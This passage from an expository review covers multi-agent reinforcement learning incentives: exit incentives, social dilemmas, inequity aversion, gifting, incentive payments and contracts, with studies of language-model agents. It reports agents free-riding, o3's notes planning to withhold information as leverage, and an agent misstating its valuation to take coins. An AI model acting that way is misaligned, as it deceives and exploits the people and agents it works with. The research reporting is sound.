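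Adding a reward for each step alive, often called an *alive bonus*, can have the opposite drawback of discouraging an agent from finishing the game. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* lists it alongside the terminal penalty as a remedy for the pendulum problem, and many standard tasks use one. But a bonus of 1 per step is worth 20 to an agent that expects to play forever, so an agent that could win 10 points by ending the game should leave it unfinished. In a competitive game, both sides receive the bonus, so the rewards no longer add up to zero.

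Fixed-length episodes remove the effect of adding a constant to the reward at each step, because every policy then receives it equally often. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), forcing all tasks to the same length is common practice in work that learns rewards from human choices. But a fixed length doesn't remove the incentive to exit if a dead agent collects zeros until time runs out, because dying still stops its losses. The charge per step also has to continue after death.

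Fixed lengths do put agents on an equal footing in other ways. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes a game in which dead players stay in place, unable to act, until everyone has died. Its developers worried that better players would live longer, get more practice and pull further ahead. They didn't see this happen over 100 million steps, but they still fixed the episode length when comparing single agents with groups.

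A designer can also set the value of death explicitly. If the absorbing state gives a reward of $r_d$ on every step, the steps after death add $\gamma r_d/(1-\gamma)$ to the agent's return. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) lets an imitation learner estimate $r_d$ from demonstrations, so that the learner favors ending the episode only if the expert's behavior suggests that doing so is good. Computing the absorbing state's value from the formula was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it step by step.

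*Potential-based shaping* is a popular way to add rewards that speed up learning, but it can't remove an exit incentive. It gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $n$ steps, all the terms in between cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second term is the same for every policy. The first depends on where and when the episode ends, so it can make some endings look better than they are. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same condition. The best policy is then the same as it was before shaping, even if that policy is to quit.

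In the game in the table, an alive bonus of 2 points per step raises the value of playing on from −20 to 20, well above the −10 for dying. The same bonus can be written as a potential of −40 in every state of play. But the rule for final states then requires giving 40 points to an agent that dies, which raises the value of dying from −10 to 30. Dying is therefore still better than playing on by 10 points.

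## Cooperation and defection when each agent keeps its own reward

When each agent keeps its own reward, it gives no weight to the rewards of others. Trained agents often harm rivals anyway, even though they gain nothing from a rival's loss as such. They also overuse common resources and leave shared work to others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a single move. A grid world has no "defect" button. Taking one apple is harmless, while stripping the whole patch ruins it for everyone, and an agent has to learn how to do either. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore applied the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. Their test for a *sequential social dilemma* works like this:

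1. Pick a measurable behavior, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating and policies above the higher one as defecting. Anything in between counts as neither.
2. Play the two kinds of policy against each other in every pairing and average the returns.
3. Enter the averages in a two-by-two table as $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$, just as for the prisoner's dilemma.

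The game is a sequential social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and agents have at least one of two motives to defect. One is *greed*, where exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with it ($T > R$). The other is *fear*, where defecting against a defector yields more reward than being exploited by it ($P > S$).

The third inequality excludes some games whose rewards are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two peaceful agents earn 3 points each, two aggressive agents earn 1 each, and an aggressive agent earns 9 against a peaceful one, which gets 0. The pair would do better by taking turns as the aggressor than by staying peaceful, so the game fails this stricter definition.

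### A beam that earns nothing

Leibo and colleagues built two games to test this. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple reappears some time after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but neither agent gains or loses points for a hit.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network and learned for 40 million steps from the reward for apples it collected. The agents fired more both when apples were slow to reappear and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful and removals were short, they rarely fired at each other.

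An agent that removes a rival can collect the apples the rival would have eaten. Suppose the map yields one apple every 5 steps and two equally quick agents split them, so each gets 2.5 apples in 25 steps. If A removes B for 25 steps, A gets all 5. Even if aiming takes A 5 steps, during which it misses half an apple, A comes out 2 apples ahead. Now suppose apples are so plentiful that each agent picks one up every other step and still leaves some behind. Removing B then gains A nothing, and A loses 2.5 apples during the 5 steps of aiming. A therefore has a reason to attack in the first case even if its reward puts no negative weight on B's score.

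Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it makes cooperation possible because a patient agent cares about retaliation. In Gathering, the time spent aiming is an immediate loss and the extra apples come later, so patience makes attacking more attractive. Fear is another reason to attack, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns removing each other.

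In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward per wolf is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the radius was larger. Some pairs met up first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

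Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the study, reports that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So an agent may be peaceful in Gathering only because it can't aim, and may hunt alone in Wolfpack because it coordinates poorly rather than because it is selfish. A payoff table can't distinguish these cases, since both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

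In Harvest, apples regrow only if some remain nearby. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that agents in this game eventually learn to keep some of their rivals out of play with a time-out beam, and the apples last because fewer agents are eating them. The surviving apples alone are therefore not evidence that the agents have learned restraint.

Some recent work replaces learning agents with programs that language models write. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) does this for Gathering, where two hits still remove a rival for 25 steps. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which automates the search for good programs, points out that cooperation among programs written this way comes from optimizing them jointly and isn't an equilibrium among self-interested agents. It is evidence that good joint behavior exists, but not that selfish learners would settle on it.

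### Hawks and doves

Two selfish agents can also end up with very unequal roles in a symmetric game. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every frame it took. Their paths met either head-on or at right angles.

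One agent learned to go straight to its target. The other learned to step aside or wait. Whichever agent happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. The paper gives the order of the payoffs but no amounts, so say a straight run is worth 10, a detour 8 and a collision −50:

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −50, −50 | 10, 8 |
| **A avoids** | 8, 10 | 8, 8 |

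This is a form of Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game. If one agent always goes straight, the other can't do better than to avoid it. If both avoid, either could gain by going straight.

This game is not a social dilemma by Leibo and colleagues' definition, which requires $R$ to exceed $S$, so the hawk is not a defector in their sense. An agent that avoids gets 8 whatever the other does, so $R$ equals $S$. The unequal outcome also has the highest total reward, at 18 compared with 16 when both avoid. Training each agent on its own reward therefore produced an efficient outcome in this game, and the only objection is that it is unfair. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many training runs ended this way, so their study is better evidence that the split can happen than that it always does.

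### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest are harder for selfish agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used both games to test a remedy in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Five agents play for 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth 1 point. An agent can also fine another 50 points, but loses 1 point itself for doing so.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river until it covers 40 percent of the water, at which point apples stop growing. The river starts out that dirty, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. In Harvest, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples are left nearby:

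| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Forever |

Because a two-by-two table can't cover five players, Hughes and colleagues compared what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. They got reliable cooperators in Harvest by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and reliable defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. Both games turned out to be social dilemmas.

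The remedy was inequity aversion, the rule under which an agent loses reward for being behind the others or ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues call the two halves envy and guilt, as shorthand. For $N$ agents, agent $i$'s reward on each step is

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own score on that step, $\alpha$ sets the strength of envy and $\beta$ the strength of guilt. The comparison uses a running total $e_i$ of recent points, which fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

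$$e_i^{t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^{t}$$

The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Even a guilt of 0.05 can matter, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and the agent loses reward on each of them. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, for example, an agent already ahead of everyone would lose a total of $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$ point, before discounting, for taking one more apple. This would cancel the reward for the apple.

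Agents trained only on their own reward failed in both games. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. But most of the group had to have guilt, because selfish agents exploit a guilty minority. Envy didn't help in Cleanup.

In Harvest the result was reversed. Making all five agents feel guilt brought only a small improvement, while a single envious agent was enough to make the apples last, because it fined the agents that took too many. This was very wasteful, since each fine destroys 51 points, as much as the group earns from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that fines used up a huge part of what the group collected.

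The difference seems to come from what each game needs. A guilty agent in Cleanup quickly learns that cleaning makes more apples for the others, which shrinks its lead. A fine can discourage an action such as overeating, but it doesn't teach an agent to clean a river.

Inequity aversion stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest. Selfish agents in these games therefore have two problems. Their incentives are bad, and the consequences of overeating arrive so late that the agents would struggle to learn from them even with good incentives. Inequity aversion helps with both because it penalizes the agent immediately.

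Envy, like any negative weight on others' rewards, can also lead an agent to harm others without gaining anything itself. In a small test game, one player had half as many apples as the other and could press a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it even though they got no apples by doing so.

### Language models in the same games

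The most recent results on these two games come from language models that were not trained on them. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five copies of the same model into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In their Cleanup, an agent picks up two tools in a row, and only seven of the 16 possible combinations clean anything. In their Harvest, an apple's value and regrowth depend on its color and ripeness. Each team played the same map five times, for up to 400 steps each time. Agents couldn't talk to each other and saw only their own scores, but they could keep notes from one trial to the next.

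Because the rules are hidden, it is possible to tell whether agents fail to cooperate because they don't know how or despite knowing how. In Cleanup, agents learned in the first two trials nearly all the tool combinations they would ever know. For nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on, whereas cleaning should have become more widespread after the first two trials if ignorance had been the main obstacle.

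Guo and colleagues measured how evenly agents shared the cleaning using the *effective number of cleaners*, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. If one agent does 60 percent and the other four do 10 percent each, the effective number is 2.5. A falling number may only mean that a team is dividing the labor. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and returns high. But teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two other models cleaned less in later trials and also earned less, which looks much more like free-riding. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The exception was the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose effective number of cleaners rose, probably because it was still learning to use the tools.

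Every team in Harvest ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5's team made its apples last much longer than the other teams did because its agents worked out that they should wait for regrowth. Its best trial was the second. From the third on, nearly all its agents concluded that holding back wasn't worth it because the other agents would strip the patches anyway.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one group. In Cleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude noted that "apples held back mostly go to others", then stopped holding back and ate as fast as the rest. That reasoning is correct for an agent that keeps only its own reward, and a more capable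 agent should reach it sooner.

These results come from three maps per game, so the ranking of the models is shaky. The failure to preserve the orchard is more convincing, because every team failed.

### Answering defection

Claude's agents had no good response to the others' greed except to copy it. An older approach builds the response into the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, wanted an agent that starts by cooperating, hits back when exploited and then forgives. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *tit-for-tat* does this by copying the partner's last move. In a game with many steps there is no single move to copy, so their agent works differently:

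1. Before the game, learn two policies by self-play. One comes from training both players on the sum of their scores, and the other from training each on its own score.
2. Start with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner deviates from it, simulate the game with and without the deviation to estimate how much the partner gained.
3. Add up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
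4. Go back to cooperating.

They tested it in Coins, the game where each player has an incentive to take the other's coins. The table compares it with three simpler strategies. "Grim" cooperates until the partner departs from the cooperative policy, then defects forever.

| Strategy | Score when paired with a copy of itself | Loss from facing a defector, compared with defecting back | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
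|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Of the agents compared, only the one that measures its partner's gain instead of its moves gives the partner a reason to cooperate. Grim sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but fails in Coins. When a partner takes a slightly different route to its own coin, Grim treats this as defection, even though it hurts nobody. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this mistake.

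The results were similar in a version of Pong where scoring earned 1 point and conceding lost 2. In Coins, a new selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against the fixed agent, but learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. The learner's reward was its own score in both cases, but its partner's behavior changed which policy earned the most.

The method needs a simulator during play, and it assumes that all players agree on what cooperating means. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximizing the players' total reward, which is reasonable in a symmetric game but not in every game.

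Language models seem to have picked up some of this behavior from their ordinary training. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of the strategies. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate and forgive, and when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds.

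*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing copies of themselves cooperated less on average when they could see more past rounds, even though a longer record gives an agent more to reciprocate. The study compared seven families of models at three stages, first as base models, then after training on demonstrations, and finally after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Averaged over six games, the longer record reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after training on demonstrations and 11 after the final stage.

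Base models are not necessarily better cooperators than fully trained models. In one game, a player can give up some of its own reward to benefit two others. Base models did so 53 to 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, whether the benefit was large or barely worth the sacrifice. Fully trained models did so only 9 to 12 percent of the time. The base models may not have understood the incentives in this game well enough to respond to them. Chance can't explain all of their cooperation, though, because they cooperated far more than half the time in some of the other games.

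### Training language models on their own rewards

None of those models had trained on the games they played. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three two-player games. They used a policy-gradient method in which each agent's reward was its own score. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed "A" and "B", all the models were more cooperative at the start and lost that cooperation during training.

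In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. One values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1, but neither knows which it is until they talk. If the agent that values the coins more always gets them all, and each agent has that role equally often, each averages 50 points per round. If both always demand everything, the coins are split evenly, and each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both scores, and a third kind with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average points per round when the finished agents met:

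| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed scores | Summed scores | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed scores | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed scores | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The first three rows form the kind of payoff table that Leibo and colleagues proposed. Greed gives an agent little reason to defect, since exploiting a cooperator earns 50.6 and cooperating with it earns 49.9. Fear is a stronger motive, because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 17.5, 10 points less than if it also defected. Training on the sum therefore solves the dilemma only if the designer controls both agents.

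Advantage Alignment tries to produce agents that are safe with strangers. An ordinary policy-gradient update makes an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than average for the agent. The new method adds a term for the partner's advantage. For agent 1 at step $t$, the two together are

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

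where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' advantages and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. Everything that multiplies $A_t^2$ acts like a weight on the partner. It is positive if agent 1's recent steps have gone well and negative if they have gone badly. The agent thus learns to help a partner that has treated it well and to hurt one that hasn't, much like tit-for-tat.

The agents averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma with the extra term and 1.0, the result of constant defection, without it. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's learner had. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an untrained but much larger model on a low reasoning setting, the selfish agent instead learned to take most of the coins, sometimes by misstating which agent was supposed to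 value them more.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, which explains part of the gap between 41.6 and 50. Three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text, a failure unrelated to incentives. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

### Whether one cooperator can persuade the rest

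A designer often controls just one agent in a group. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether that agent could persuade the others to cooperate. Two teams of five language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team discusses its move and then votes. Both teams get 3 points if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets −6. Three of the later rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much, which makes defecting late much more tempting.

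Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written. Models on teams without this fine-tuned "seed" cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. One seed among four ordinary teammates raised the rate to 62.2 percent, and more seeds raised it further, up to 95.6 percent. A single seed also increased cooperation among Llama models, from about 65 to 92 percent, and had a smaller and more erratic effect on Mistral models.

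To test whether the seeds' arguments were responsible for the cooperation, the researchers let the seeds announce their votes but not give reasons. With one seed, cooperation dropped from 62 to 38 percent, which is decent evidence for persuasion. The results with more seeds are harder to interpret. Three or four seeds are a majority on a team of five, yet cooperation reached only 50 percent when they were muted, with a combined score of exactly 0. Both numbers would result if the muted seeds won every vote on their own team, so that it always cooperated, but lost the game because the other team always defected.

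Hsing and colleagues also deliberately left retaliation out of the examples the seeds learned from, keeping only arguments for cooperating whatever the other side did. That may make a seed more persuasive, but it is the opposite of what Lerer and Peysakhovich built. Piche and colleagues' unconditional cooperators did very badly against agents trained to exploit them.

In a second test, 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to stay alive and were told to exploit each other. Fine-tuned agents completed 91.5 percent of trades, and ordinary agents completed 21.6 percent. The fine-tuned population contained no ordinary agents, so the result shows that the training carried over to a new game, not that cooperation spread from one agent to another.

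### When helping is free

In all these dilemmas, an agent has a motive not to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* Ten copies of a language model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder lost nothing by sending a copy and kept its own. The instructions told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. Over the game's 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204 tasks.

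Sending information doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so an agent that places zero weight on others is indifferent to sending it. Any positive weight makes sending the better choice, and only a negative weight gives the agent a direct reason to refuse.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When requests were automatic, the agents only had to send what others asked for and submit finished tasks, and when sending was automatic, they only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total, and the share of requests that agents answered truthfully in the ordinary game.

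| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

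(A figure above 100 percent means that agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information readily but was bad at asking for it, which is a failure of competence. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when information was sent automatically, but terribly when the agents chose whether to send it. About 39 percent of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

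Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini were all unwilling rather than unable. This is doubtful for o3-mini. It answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, and automating the requests cut its output from 50 to 17 percent. Not having to make requests shouldn't make an otherwise capable agent do worse. The automatic system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have received more requests than they could handle, which would also be a problem of competence.

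Two of the remedies they tried help show whether the agents were unable to cooperate or unwilling to. One was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The other was a three-line protocol in the instructions, telling agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit when ready. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100, while the protocol raised it by 83 percent. That fits an agent that could help but had no reason to. GPT-5 mini gained more from the protocol (99 percent) than from the bonus (75 percent), so it may partly have failed to work out what "cooperate" required. The bonus raised o3-mini's output by only 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was mainly unwilling.

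The data don't fully support the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. General ability and output were almost uncorrelated across the eight models ($r = 0.16$), and a sample that small can reveal only a very strong relationship. All eight are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The finding more likely to hold up is that an instruction to maximize the group's revenue didn't work like a shared reward, even in a game where agents lost nothing by following it.

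## Payments, contracts and tournament rules that change the incentive

The $1,000 bonus that Yadav and colleagues added from outside the game nearly tripled o3's output. It gave agents a reason to help without giving them a share of each other's revenue. Agents can also pay each other out of their own scores, which keeps the total the same but can change how much each agent gains by helping.

### Gifts

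Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *peer rewarding* for any setup in which agents can deliberately influence each other's rewards. They studied the simplest kind, *gifting*, which adds a "give" action to an agent's usual moves and leaves the agent to learn when to use it. They compared three versions:

- *Zero-sum:* the giver loses what the receivers gain.
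- *Fixed budget:* each agent starts an episode with 40 points that it can only give away.
- *Replenishable budget:* an agent starts with nothing to give and gains one point to give away for every two apples it picks.

In the two budget versions, giving costs the agent nothing and adds new points to the game.

Ten agents with deep Q-networks played Harvest, the game of regrowing apples. Each could fire a "gifting beam" that split 1 point equally among everyone in range, or a second beam with the same range that removed rivals for 25 steps. Without gifts, the agents greedily stripped the apple patches and earned little from roughly the 1,500th to the 3,500th training episode. They recovered by learning to keep enough rivals out of play for the apples to last. Agents with either budget version of gifting went through the same collapse. Only the agents with zero-sum gifts avoided it, and they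 reached their best returns almost 2,000 episodes sooner.

This may have had little to do with generosity. Early in training, the agents often act at random and sometimes give by accident. With a zero-sum gift, the giver loses a point only if another agent is in range, so the agents had an early reason to remove nearby rivals, and they learned to aim. While the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but kept more rivals out of play.

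Lupu and Precup also tested the agents with both beams switched off. For part of training, the zero-sum agents picked apples more sustainably than the others, which suggests that gifts had encouraged some restraint. But by the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving, and all of them were greedy without the beams.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that adding zero-sum gifts to a one-shot game creates no new equilibrium in which agents play fixed actions. An agent that gives $g$ points loses $g$ whatever the others do, and what it receives doesn't depend on what it gives, so it always does better by giving nothing. In a single prisoner's dilemma, both agents still defect.

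Gifts can still help agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists. In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, hunting together brings 2 points each, foraging always brings 1, and hunting alone brings −6 in the standard version. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts at least seven times in eight. Agents that could give gifts during training learned to hunt together more often. Wang and colleagues say the gifts reduce the partner's risk, which is a little puzzling, because the partner keeps the gift whether it hunts or forages. Since the gift doesn't make hunting any better relative to foraging, the benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. In repeated games, an agent can make its behavior depend on earlier gifts, which makes new equilibria possible.

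### Paying another agent to do the work

A payment works better as an incentive if it follows a particular action. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, each agent learns how its payments will change what other agents learn. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the payer does best if it can stop paying once the other agent has acquired the habit.

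Chelărescu measures exploitation by comparing an agent's return when it learns independently with its return, including payments, when it accepts incentives:

$$e = \max(0,\; G_{\text{independent}} - G_{\text{incentives}})$$

The main test was a two-agent version of Escape Room. One agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave through a door and earn 1.1 points. Agents that learned independently ended up staying where they were and scored 0 points each. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever. The other then stopped paying it and kept the full 1.1 points, while the first kept pulling the lever at a loss.

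The exploited agent could have earned 0 by staying put, so it was also failing to maximize its own reward. More exploration might have helped it avoid exploitation. The measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how well agents do when they learn independently. In the original game the door is worth 10 points, and independent learners both rush to it and lose 1 point each. An agent that loses 1 point at the lever then doesn't count as exploited, even if its partner keeps all 10. Chelărescu lowered the reward to 1.1 for this reason.

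The proposed defense is an extra action that rejects incoming payments. The sender still loses the points, which should teach it to make better offers. In the test, this stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying put. The game left little room for a fair deal, since both agents gained only if the payment was between 1 and 1.1. Rejecting payments is also an indirect defense against a partner that stops paying, because it can keep an agent from acquiring the habit but doesn't help once the payments have stopped.

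In Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river ended with about 100 points and the agent that paid it ended with about −60, although each earned about 5 when learning independently. Whenever the payer cut its payments, the cleaner stopped working. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) contrasts LIO's payments with gifts that come out of the giver's own reward. Limiting gifts to a share of what the giver has just earned should prevent losses like the payer's, but it wouldn't stop a payer from ending the arrangement.

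### A binding promise

LIO does not require an agent to keep paying. Suppose that before A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each makes a binding promise to pay the other 2.5 points if the other cooperates.

- If both cooperate, each pays 2.5 and receives 2.5, so both still get 3.
- If A cooperates and B defects, B has to pay A. A gets $0 + 2.5 = 2.5$ and B gets $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$.
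- If both defect, nobody pays and both get 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant for both agents, although each still maximizes only its own points. Any promise above 2 would have this effect, because without the promises, defecting gains an agent 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector.

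Both promises are necessary. If only B promises, A cooperates and B defects, and each gets 2.5, which is better than 1 but worse than 3.

Letting each agent choose its own promise also gives each a reason to promise a little less than the other. If A promises 2.5 and B only 2.1, both still cooperate, but B ends up with 3.4 points and A with 2.6. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that promises each player makes independently can't secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It helps to combine the promises into a single agreement that takes effect only if both agents accept it.

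The agents must also want more points. If each were trained on its lead over the other, neither would gain by signing.

In the same game, players who use Willis and colleagues' reward sharing have to hand over at least 40 percent of everything they earn. With the promises, the payments cancel out if both players cooperate. But in a long game, the agents would need to set a payment for every relevant action in every situation. Willis and colleagues prefer sharing because agents agree on it once, before they start. Like the promises, sharing has to be binding. They suggest using legal contracts, "smart contracts" that a computer program executes automatically, or having each agent act through a program that the others can inspect beforehand.

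### Contracts in longer games

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, extended such agreements to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies payments for particular actions in particular states and can include a fee for signing. The payments always add up to zero. If every agent accepts, the contract changes their rewards for the rest of the game, and if any agent refuses, they play the original game. Agents who sign can still take any action, with the payments added to or subtracted from their rewards, whereas the contracts that Hughes and colleagues used for alliances fixed the agents' actions.

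Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents see the full state and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* produces the highest possible total score. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any point in the game onward, which rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the proof. Without a contract each agent gets 1, so B will accept any contract that leaves it with at least 1. The highest possible total is 6, so A can keep at most 5. A gets 5 by proposing a contract with payments that make both agents cooperate and a signing fee of 2 from B. Since A keeps everything above B's 1 point, A wants the total to be as large as possible.

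The same reasoning shows that the outcome can be unfair, because all the gains go to the agent that makes the offer. Christoffersen and colleagues show that trying to fix this by letting several agents make proposals can leave the total reward below the maximum. They suggest limiting the size of payments instead, though this may also reduce the total.

They tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents could agree on a payment for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, they could agree on a charge for picking an apple that had few other apples nearby. In a third game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance lost 100 points per step and each car lost 1, so the cars had no reason to make way unless the ambulance paid them.

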